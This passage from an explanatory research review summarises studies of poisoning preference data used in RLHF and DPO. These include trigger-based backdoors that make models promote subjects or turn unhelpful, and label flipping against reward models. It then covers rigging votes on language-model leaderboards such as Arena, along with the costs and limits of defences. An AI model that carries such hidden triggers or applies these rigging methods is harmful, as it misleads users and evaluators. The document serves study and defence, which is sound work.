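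| Fu and colleagues | 22 language models | HH-RLHF | 3% | preferred responses rewritten, trigger added | mention a subject after the trigger | mentions up by 0.7 to 82 percentage points | clean model |
| Fu and colleagues | 22 language models | UltraFeedback | 5% | labels reversed, trigger added | lower one quality after the trigger | scores down by 13 to 33 points | clean model |
| *Aligning to Illusions* | reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters | HH-RLHF | up to 50% | random labels reversed | none | average score gap halved at 16% and 33% | no labels reversed |
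| *Aligning to Illusions* | the same two | HH-RLHF | 30% | labels of clear or close pairs reversed | none | smaller model changed 23% or 40% of its preferences | no labels reversed |

The effects reported for Fu and colleagues are averages over four subjects or four qualities.

Earlier studies had shown that such attacks can work. *RLHFPoison* (2023) reversed labels and tested models with up to 13 billion parameters. An earlier version of that work, *On the Exploitability of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, reports an attack meant to produce longer answers when a trigger is present. The corrupted model wrote a longer answer than the clean one on 70% of prompts with the trigger and 54% without it. Rando and Tramèr also corrupted preference data in this period. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) added new comparisons instead of changing existing ones. In one case it added 2,000, or 5.1% of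 the data. *PoisonBench* then applied one procedure to many models and showed how much the outcome depends on the model. *Aligning to Illusions* measured how damage grows with the share of random errors.

### Lower accuracy

Researchers usually test a reward model by measuring how often it agrees with annotators on comparisons kept out of training. Random labeling errors reduce this accuracy surprisingly little. In *Aligning to Illusions*, reversing 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. With 30% reversed, the smaller model's accuracy was still above 61%. It fell to chance only when half the labels were reversed, which leaves no information about people's preferences in the labels.

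Simple arithmetic explains most of this. If 70% of people prefer *x* to *y* and a tenth of all labels are reversed at random, 66% of the labels still favour *x*. The model gives *x* a smaller lead but still ranks it first. This is why the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses halved long before accuracy collapsed.

Reversing 10% of the labels changed the model's preference on 11% of pairs. The model also came to rely more on length. The correlation between a response's length and its score was 0.16 with clean labels and 0.39 with half of them reversed. Reversing half the labels leaves pure noise, so a model trained on noise still ranked responses partly by length.

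Large errors in real data can also go unnoticed. *Aligning to Illusions* cites a scoring bug in UltraFeedback that people found only by inspecting the data by hand, months after the release. Correcting the bug changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples.

### Promotion of one response

Wu and colleagues took the response that the clean reward model scored lowest and tried to raise it above the others. They counted an attempt as a success if the response scored at least as high as another response. Reversing 0.3% of the labels, or about 90 of 30,000, succeeded 100% of the time. Demoting the highest-scoring response took no more reversals. Accuracy on other comparisons hardly fell, since so few labels barely affect an average.

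They attribute this extreme result to the dataset, which repeats a limited set of prompts and responses. The target therefore has many identical or similar copies, and labels reversed on those copies all push its score the same way. In other settings the attacks needed far more labels:

- For product recommendations, reversing 1% of the labels succeeded 60–70% of the time and 5% succeeded every time.
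- For three simulated robots, reversing 10% succeeded about 90% of the time on one and just over half the time on the other two.
- For video games, the best attack succeeded nearly half the time with 5% reversed.

They repeated these experiments five times with newly collected data but ran the language model experiment only once, because of its cost. The 0.3% figure is therefore better as evidence that such weak spots exist than as an estimate of what an attack on another dataset would need.

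Most of the theory assumes linear reward models. On the product data, the attacker had to reverse 10% of the labels to be certain of success against a linear model, twice as many as against a neural network.

Finding the best attack can be hard here too. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, note that it is NP-hard in general to decide whether reversing some set of labels can make DPO produce a model the attacker has chosen. But Wu and colleagues did not need the best set, and their simple rules of thumb often did as well as optimisation methods that needed more computation, and sometimes much better.

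### Behaviour tied to a trigger

In Fu and colleagues' first attack, the median model mentioned the attacker's subject in a larger share of its responses than the clean model did when the trigger was present, a difference of 21 percentage points. Without the trigger, 19 of the 22 models stayed within two points of the clean model on average, so someone testing them on ordinary prompts would probably not notice the attack.

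Larger models were not consistently safer. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the increase was 8 points for the smallest model, 78 for the one with 14 billion parameters and 54 for the one with 32 billion. In the Llama-2 family, it fell from 67 points at 7 billion parameters to 12 at 13 billion. Results also varied by subject within a single model. The share of Llama-3-8b's responses that mentioned one political figure rose by 86 points, while the share that mentioned a car brand rose by only 6. Fu and colleagues report one result for each model and subject, so chance differences between training runs may explain part of this variation.

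A low figure does not show that a model resists such attacks, because the effect can vary widely with the trigger. With the same car brand and seven other triggers, the increase in Llama-3-8b ranged from 5 to 97 points. Yi-1.5-9b was the most resistant model, with an average increase of 0.7 points. Even when it was trained for five passes over the corrupted data instead of one, mentions of two subjects stayed below 10%. However, it was not tested with the other triggers.

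The second attack lowered helpfulness by 21 to 58 points on a 100-point scale, but honesty by no more than 12. In Llama-3-8b, helpfulness fell from 64 to 16 when the trigger was present. Rewording the trigger weakened the effect but did not always remove it. Six rewordings lowered helpfulness by 2 to 19 points. In another test, which used dates as triggers, the corrupted models also became less helpful with later dates that had not appeared in training. A developer who finds one trigger may therefore miss others that set off the same behaviour.

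Promoting a subject could also make the response less helpful. The clean version of Qwen-1.5-14b beat the dataset's preferred response on helpfulness 58% of the time, while the corrupted versions did so 26–51% of the time when the trigger was present. Helpfulness did not fall in Phi-2, a much less vulnerable model. Each figure comes from 100 prompts, so differences of a few points mean little.

### How the effect grows with the share corrupted

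Fu and colleagues varied the corrupted share from 0.01% to 5% and fitted an equation for how often the model mentions the subject. For Llama-3-8b and the car brand, it is

log *f* = 143.37*r* − 7.41

where *f* is the fraction of responses that mention the brand, *r* is the fraction of comparisons corrupted, and the logarithm is natural. The equation gives these values:

| Share corrupted | Responses that mention the brand |
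|---|---|
| 0% | 0.06% |
| 0.1% | 0.07% |
| 1% | 0.25% |
| 3% | 4.5% |
| 5% | 79% |

In Fu and colleagues' equation for this attack, each additional percentage point of corrupted data multiplies the mentions by about four. Nearly all of the increase therefore comes from the last two points, and the first tenth of a point adds almost nothing. This seems to contradict their conclusion that even a minimal amount of corrupted data can substantially change a model's behaviour.

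The equation also cannot hold in general. For the political figure, the fitted version predicts mentions in 189% of responses when 3% of the data are corrupted, so the curve must flatten before that point. The attack by Wu and colleagues succeeded with 0.3% of the data corrupted, on a more repetitive dataset and with a different aim, so no single share of corrupted data separates safe from unsafe datasets.

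### Random and chosen errors

When a fixed share of labels is wrong, the damage depends on which ones they are. *Aligning to Illusions* compares two ways of choosing 30% of the pairs to reverse. Reversing the labels of the clearest pairs left the reward model's signal largely intact, and 23% of the smaller model's preferences changed. Reversing the closest pairs nearly destroyed the signal, and 40% of the smaller model's preferences changed, almost as many as the 44% that changed when half of all labels were reversed at random.

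The paper concludes that structured corruption does far more damage than random noise at the same rate. Its results support this only for close pairs, since corrupting the clearest pairs did little harm. Neither way of selecting pairs aimed to promote a particular response. Someone with that aim gains far more by concentrating the errors on comparisons that involve the response. If the 90 reversed labels in the attack by Wu and colleagues had been spread at random, they would have affected only about one in 333 of the comparisons that involve the target.

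### From the reward model to the language model

A corrupted reward model affects users only if it changes the language model trained with it. Wu and colleagues tested whether it does. Without the attack, the trained language model chose the target response less than 1% of the time. It chose that response 93% of the time when 1% of the labels were reversed, and 99% of the time when 5% were reversed. The attack's effect therefore remained almost fully after reinforcement learning, though they tested only one randomly chosen target.

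Other studies found a weaker link between the reward model's accuracy and the language model's behavior. In *RLHFPoison*, a reward model that judged safety more accurately did not necessarily produce a safer language model. According to the paper, the attack had a weaker effect on the final model partly because it changed only the reward model's data.

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a similar gap for DPO, which has no separate reward model. The attack corrupted 10% of HH-RLHF pairs to make two models express a negative view of AI after a trigger. Both models did so more often on new prompts, and their benchmark scores still improved. But their preference for the attacker's responses on the training pairs carried over only partly to what they wrote, so learning to rate a response above an alternative is evidently easier than learning to produce one like it.

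*Aligning to Illusions* used the reward models to select responses rather than to train a language model. For each of 200 prompts, a language model wrote 64 responses, a corrupted reward model selected the one it scored highest, and the clean reward model scored that choice. The gain over picking at random shrank as more labels were reversed. It had to disappear at 50%, and did, because labels reversed half the time carry no information about which response is preferred. More worryingly, every corrupted model gave its own choices higher scores as the number of candidates grew, so a developer who watched only those scores would see steady improvement.

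Attacks on preference data also have less effect than attacks on the example responses that models learn to imitate in an earlier stage of training. When Fu and colleagues corrupted those examples instead, mentions increased by an average of 86 points for Phi-2, compared with 4 for the preference data attack, and by 95 points for Llama-3-8b, compared with 43.

### Filters and robust losses

Wu and colleagues tested three defences on the LLaMA-7B reward model. One removes comparisons with unusual features. Another trains an initial model and drops the comparisons it fits worst. The third, ALIBI, adds controlled randomness to the labels and corrects for it afterwards. With 0.3% of labels reversed, none had a significant effect on the attack. ALIBI did better on product recommendations. There, it reduced the success rate of an attack on 10% of the labels from 100% to about 60% for promotion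 and 40% for demotion.

The defences probably fail because the corrupted labels agree with one another. If an attacker reverses most of the labels about one response, a model trained on them fits the false labels well, and the remaining honest ones look like outliers. The second defence also wastes data, because it discards 1.5 times as many comparisons as the attacker is allowed to reverse, and a developer would not know the attacker's limit.

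Fu and colleagues report the strongest result for a filter. They scored the UltraFeedback comparisons for how well they teach a model to follow instructions, and trained only on the top 10%. In Llama-3-8b, the attack then lowered helpfulness by 8 points instead of 48. However, the filter discards 90% of the data, and the test does not show that it found the corrupted pairs, because keeping a random 10% would also have reduced their number, from 3,098 to about 310, and shortened the training. Fu and colleagues do not report that comparison. Screening the model's answers with a safety classifier had almost no effect on the loss of helpfulness, probably because an unhelpful answer can still be safe.

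The researchers also tried to repair models after training. Llama-3-8b mentioned the political figure in 7,397 of 8,552 responses after the attack. Retraining it on good answers to prompts with the trigger reduced that number to 18, and training it to avoid the corrupted responses reduced it to 0. The developer must know the trigger to use the first repair and have the corrupted examples to use the second. The clean model mentioned him 36 times, so both repairs also removed some ordinary mentions.

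Changing the loss function, the measure of error that training minimises, helps more against general noise than against a trigger. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) reversed labels with a probability that depended on features of the comparison. As the share of reversed labels grew, plain DPO and the related method SimPO lost accuracy fastest, and three robust versions lost less. The paper's own method, FA-DPO, did best and didn't lose performance on clean data. One of the three robust versions, rDPO, corrects the loss by assuming that a small share of labels is wrong. Against the trigger attack in *PoisonBench*, rDPO did only slightly better than plain DPO, with an average drop of 28.6 points instead of 30.0.

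The correction assumes that errors are spread across the data. But nearly every label is false among the prompts with a trigger, so the model has no majority of correct labels to learn from there. Even with IPO, the best of the five losses in that test, there was a drop of 22.7 points. IPO also made the model behave less like a clean one when the trigger was absent.

*Best-of-Venom* found that attempts to detect the corrupted comparisons were ineffective. Training the reward model and the language model on separate data did help, presumably because the same corrupted examples could no longer influence both.

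### Corrupted annotators

In these experiments the attacker chooses which comparisons to corrupt, whereas a briber corrupts people. An annotator controls only the comparisons assigned to her. The attacker in *PoisonBench* also rewrites responses and adds triggers to prompts, which an annotator usually can't do. Someone who runs the training software could do all of this. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes such an attacker, who reverses labels only on a chosen topic.

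Wu and colleagues point out that 70 annotators produced the roughly 330,000 question-answer pairs behind their safety dataset, so four of them could corrupt nearly 6%. This is about twenty times the share that their attack needed, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the attack could reverse any label in the dataset, while annotators could corrupt only their own. If annotators received their comparisons at random, four of them would have labelled only about five of the 90 comparisons that the attack reversed, though they might be able to reverse other labels of their own to similar effect.

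They recommend using many annotators, each with a small part of the data, and taking a majority vote on every comparison, but they tested neither measure. Suppose 6% of annotators are corrupted and three people judge each pair. If all honest annotators prefer *x*, the corrupted ones can make *y* win on about 1% of pairs, compared with 6% when one person judges each pair. But if honest annotators prefer *x* by only 60 to 40, the corrupted ones raise *y*'s chance of winning from 35% to 40% with three judges, and from 40% to 44% with one. The vote therefore protects clear preferences well but hardly helps with close ones, and it needs three times as many labels.

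Removing suspicious annotators can also change the result of a vote. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) dropped annotators whose answers were highly inconsistent, which reversed the majority's judgement of whether a response was harmful on 18.6% of prompts. They argue that many of the removed answers did not express real preferences, but a filter with this much effect gives considerable power to whoever sets it.

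Developers also can't rely on annotators to notice that someone has altered their answers. In *Aligning to Illusions*, 50 people chose between responses and then had to justify their choices. In 200 cases the page showed them the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it, and they noticed 9% of the time.

The methods compared in *PoisonBench* all learn from pooled comparisons. None of the experiments compared how the same corrupted annotators affect an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, which ranks responses much as Borda does, with how they affect a model based on majorities or the median annotator. Such a test would need several people to judge the same responses, and a record of who gave each answer.

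## Vote manipulation on public leaderboards of language models

Several websites rank language models by asking visitors which of two answers they prefer. Most of them fit a Bradley–Terry model to the votes, as developers do when they train reward models. In one simulation, about 700 false votes added to 1.7 million real ones took a model from second place to first. Researchers have tested such attacks only on recorded votes, so their results indicate that an attack could work but don't show that anyone has carried one out.

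### How Arena collects and counts votes

The best-known of these leaderboards began as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena and, The Decoder reports, is now called Arena. A visitor types a prompt, gets answers from two randomly chosen models, and votes for one answer or declares a tie. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Each vote compares two models rather than ranking all of them, and one person can cast many votes.

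Under Arena's policy, last updated in April 2026, a model needs at least 1,000 votes to be listed on the leaderboard. Publicly available models usually have an equal chance of appearing in a vote, but new and leading models may appear more often, and Arena reweights the votes to compensate when it fits the ranking. Developers can also test unreleased models under anonymous labels.

The site first used Elo ratings, which change after every contest, as in chess. It now computes Bradley–Terry scores and converts them to the Elo scale. As Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Leaderboard Hacking*, a Bradley–Terry fit gives old and new votes the same weight, so a false vote doesn't lose its effect as it ages.

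Arena also corrects for some biases. Since March 2026 it has turned 10% of ordinary chats into comparisons between two random models, and since May the votes from these comparisons have counted towards the leaderboard. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, these votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same organisation as the model used earlier in the chat, so Arena added a term to the fit for each bias. This works for a bias that many voters share and that depends on something the site records, but not for a few dishonest voters who favour one model, because their votes look like evidence that the model is better.

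### How many votes an attacker needs

Three studies have simulated attackers who add votes. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) and *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) both used about 1.7 million recorded votes on 129 models. Fleisig and colleagues used a smaller release, with about 100,000 votes on 55 models. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) removed votes instead.

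| Study | Change to the votes | Count | Share of recorded votes | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, Nasr and colleagues | add votes for the target | 696 | 0.04% | second place to first |
| Huang, Nasr and colleagues | add votes for the target | 3,127 | 0.18% | fifth place to first |
| Huang, Nasr and colleagues | add votes for the target | 381 | 0.02% | last place up to 125th |
| Min and colleagues | manipulate only comparisons that include the target | 20,000 | 1.2% | up about 4 places |
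| Min and colleagues | manipulate every comparison | 20,000 | 1.2% | up about 10 places |
| Fleisig and colleagues | manipulate every comparison | under 2,000 | under 2% | up 2 or 3 places |
| Fleisig and colleagues | manipulate every comparison | up to 10,000 | up to 10% | up as many as 20 places |
| Huang, Shen and colleagues | remove votes | 2 | 0.003% | second place to first |

The first two studies count votes differently, which makes their results look further apart than they are. Huang, Nasr and colleagues count only the votes an attacker casts on comparisons that include the target, while Min and colleagues count every comparison the attacker sees, even if the attacker abstains. With 129 models, a given model appears in about one comparison in 65, so the attacker who cast 696 votes in Huang, Nasr and colleagues' study had to go through 45,000 comparisons. At that rate, the target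 in Min and colleagues' simulation appeared in only about 310 of the 20,000 comparisons. Those 310 votes moved it up about four places, close to the 381 votes that moved the last-placed model up four in the other study.

The figure of 696 probably understates the total number of votes cast. The simulated attacker recognises the target with 95% accuracy. If she also mistakes other models for it 5% of the time, she would cast more than 2,000 misplaced votes over 45,000 comparisons. The figure seems to exclude these. Min and colleagues write that hundreds of new votes can improve a ranking, but their main results use 20,000.

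A tiny share of all votes can be a much larger share of the votes on one model. The model that rose from second place had about 20,000 recorded votes, so 696 more increased its total by 3.5%. The model that rose from fifth place had about 48,000 and needed 6.6% more.

The number of places a model gains is also an uneven measure of manipulation. Fleisig and colleagues found that a model is easiest to move when many others score slightly higher, because a small rise then takes it past all of them. Models in second to fourth place were harder to move than those further down.

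They also found that the number of false votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the total number of votes on the leaderboard. This matches the theory for elections with a clear favourite, which is expected when most models on a leaderboard differ in quality. Fleisig and colleagues report that the live text leaderboard has more than 5 million votes, so 2% would now be about 100,000.

Careless votes do less damage to a leaderboard than targeted ones, as in elections. Huang, Shen and colleagues cite a case study by Zhao and co-authors in which replacing 10% of the votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places.

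### Votes that do not include the promoted model

Manipulating every comparison raised the target model about ten places, compared with four when only the comparisons that included it were manipulated. In another test by Min and colleagues, the target rose five or six places, from about 92nd, even though it appeared in none of the new comparisons.

The simplest explanation is that a vote against a rival lowers the rival's score, whichever model it loses to. In the seven-voter example, one of *b*'s supporters lowered *a*'s Borda score in the same way, by ranking *c* and *d* above *a*.

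A vote between two models can change the order of two others. Suppose *a* has beaten *c* by 60 votes to 40, and *b* has beaten *d* by 60 to 40, but *a* and *b* have never been compared. If *c* and *d* have 50 votes each against each other, *a* and *b* get the same score. One more vote for *c* puts *c* slightly above *d*. Beating *c* now counts for more than beating *d*, so *a* moves ahead of *b*, and the fitted ranking model predicts that 50.5% of people would prefer *a* to *b*.

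This happens because *a* and *b* have faced different opponents. If they had met every other model equally often, their order would be the Borda order and this could not happen. Models on a leaderboard don't all meet equally often, so such votes do have an effect. But each model has met many others, so a single vote has only a tiny effect.

An attacker who uses indirect votes must recognise many models instead of one, which is harder. Min and colleagues built a classifier that picked the right model out of 25 about 79% of the time. When the attacker could not identify the models in half of the comparisons, the gain fell from about ten places to between four and six. In their most realistic simulation, with 25 models, about 23,000 recorded votes and an imperfect classifier, four targets rose one to nine places. An attacker who manipulated only the target's own comparisons, and always recognised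 the target, raised it one to three places.

### Two votes out of 57,477

Huang, Shen and colleagues ask how few of the existing votes someone would have to remove to change which model comes first, without assuming an attacker. Checking every set of votes would take far too long, so they estimate how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models, remove the votes that contribute most, and fit the scores again. The second fit confirms every change they report, but the method can miss smaller sets that would also work.

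Removing two of the 57,477 votes in a Chatbot Arena release was enough to change which model ranked first. The top two models were both versions of GPT-4, 0125 and 1106. The paper is inconsistent about which one originally led, but 1106 lost both of the removed votes, so removing them must have raised it from second place to first.

In those two votes, people had preferred the answers of models ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets have a large effect on a Bradley–Terry fit. If the fit gives a model a 90% chance of beating a weak opponent, a loss leaves it 0.9 wins short of the prediction, while a win puts it only 0.1 above. Removing one such loss raises the model's score about as much as adding nine wins over the same opponent. An attacker who can add votes but not remove them gains much more from a win over a model of similar strength than from a win over a weak one.

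Reversing the two votes instead of removing them would shift the scores further in the same direction, so the margin of victory in this dataset, which counts changed votes, is at most two.

Other datasets were less fragile:

| Dataset | Votes or games removed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Basketball games (NBA) | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
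| Webdev Arena (web design) | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, judged by a language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench, judged by people | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest that MT-bench's ranking is more stable because its 80 questions were carefully designed and its human judges were experts. The expert judges can't be the main reason, because the ranking was nearly as stable with a language model as the judge. MT-bench also compares only six models, so the gap between the top two may have been wider. The basketball result suggests that close contests at the top are a weakness of such rankings in general, not just those of language models.

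When two votes out of 57,477 decide first place, the top two models are effectively tied. Arena also publishes confidence intervals, and rankings based on them can show such models as equal, similar to the repair Goibert and colleagues proposed for near ties. Ranking this way doesn't remove the problem entirely. In some datasets, a model that held first place alone no longer did after a small share of the votes was removed.

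### What defences cost an attacker

Huang, Nasr and colleagues add up three costs of an attack: building a tool to recognise the target model, obtaining user accounts, and paying for each comparison. They estimate that attacking a site without defences would cost about $440, nearly all of it for the tool. This figure is hypothetical because the site already had some protection against bots.

If the operator limited each account to 100 comparisons, the attack that took 45,000 would need 450 accounts, and a login requirement makes each account harder to get. The operator could also reject repeated prompts. The attacker would then have to learn to recognise the target model's answer to each new prompt, at an estimated $2.20 per prompt, or about $99,000 for 45,000 comparisons. Rejecting repeated prompts would do little to stop someone who can recognise a model from any answer, as its developer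 may be able to.

Another defence is to look for voters who behave unlike everyone else. In tests by Huang, Nasr and colleagues, this caught attackers who voted at random whenever the target was absent, but missed those who followed the public ranking in those comparisons. The operator could publish slightly inaccurate scores so that anyone who copies them stands out. Larger errors make the copying easier to detect but the leaderboard less useful. Min and colleagues found that an attacker who mixed in some normal votes lowered the detection rate to 20% and kept more than 85% of her gain.

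The operator can also filter individual votes rather than voters. Min and colleagues discarded any vote for a model whose chance of winning, estimated from past results, was below 30%. The target still rose six or seven places because false votes between models of similar strength passed the filter. Such a filter also discards honest votes for unlikely winners, which may include the two votes that decided first place in the GPT-4 example.

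Fleisig and colleagues propose changing the ranking rule. They adapt Nauru's version of the Borda count to Bradley–Terry. Nauru's version gives one point for first place, half a point for second, a third of a point for third and so on. They tested their rule only against an attacker who adds copies of an existing model to the leaderboard, not against false votes. The largest gain with this attack fell from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81.

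### What the operator has disclosed and changed

Both teams that studied the 1.7 million votes warned the operator, one in August 2024 and the other in September. In a note included in the paper by Huang, Nasr and colleagues, Chatbot Arena said it knew of no attempt to manipulate the leaderboard. Three of the paper's authors had also co-written the paper that introduced Chatbot Arena, so their team was not fully independent of the site. At that time the site already limited how fast people could vote and looked for malicious users, and it was adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to block bots.

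Arena has since recorded several changes that make false votes harder to cast or count:

- In September 2025 it began removing votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns.
- In January 2026 it applied its filters more consistently, including the one for answers that reveal a model's identity. Rankings changed very little.
- In March 2026 it stopped letting other people vote on a user's video comparisons.

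The September entry does not give the number of votes removed. It describes them as arbitrary, which suggests careless voters more than organised ones. No entry from August 2025 to October 2026 reports a confirmed case of rigging. Anonymous users online have claimed that they rigged the ranking to win bets, but nobody has verified this. The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that no rigging occurred, because the more careful attackers in the simulations usually escaped detection.

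Developers can also improve a model's rank without false votes, in ways that a filter for dishonest voters would not catch. Arena allows them to test several versions of a model before release, and critics object that they can then publish only the best. The highest of several noisy scores is likely to be too high even if every voter is honest. Fleisig and colleagues raised models by up to 15 places by adding real votes on prompts in languages where those models did well.
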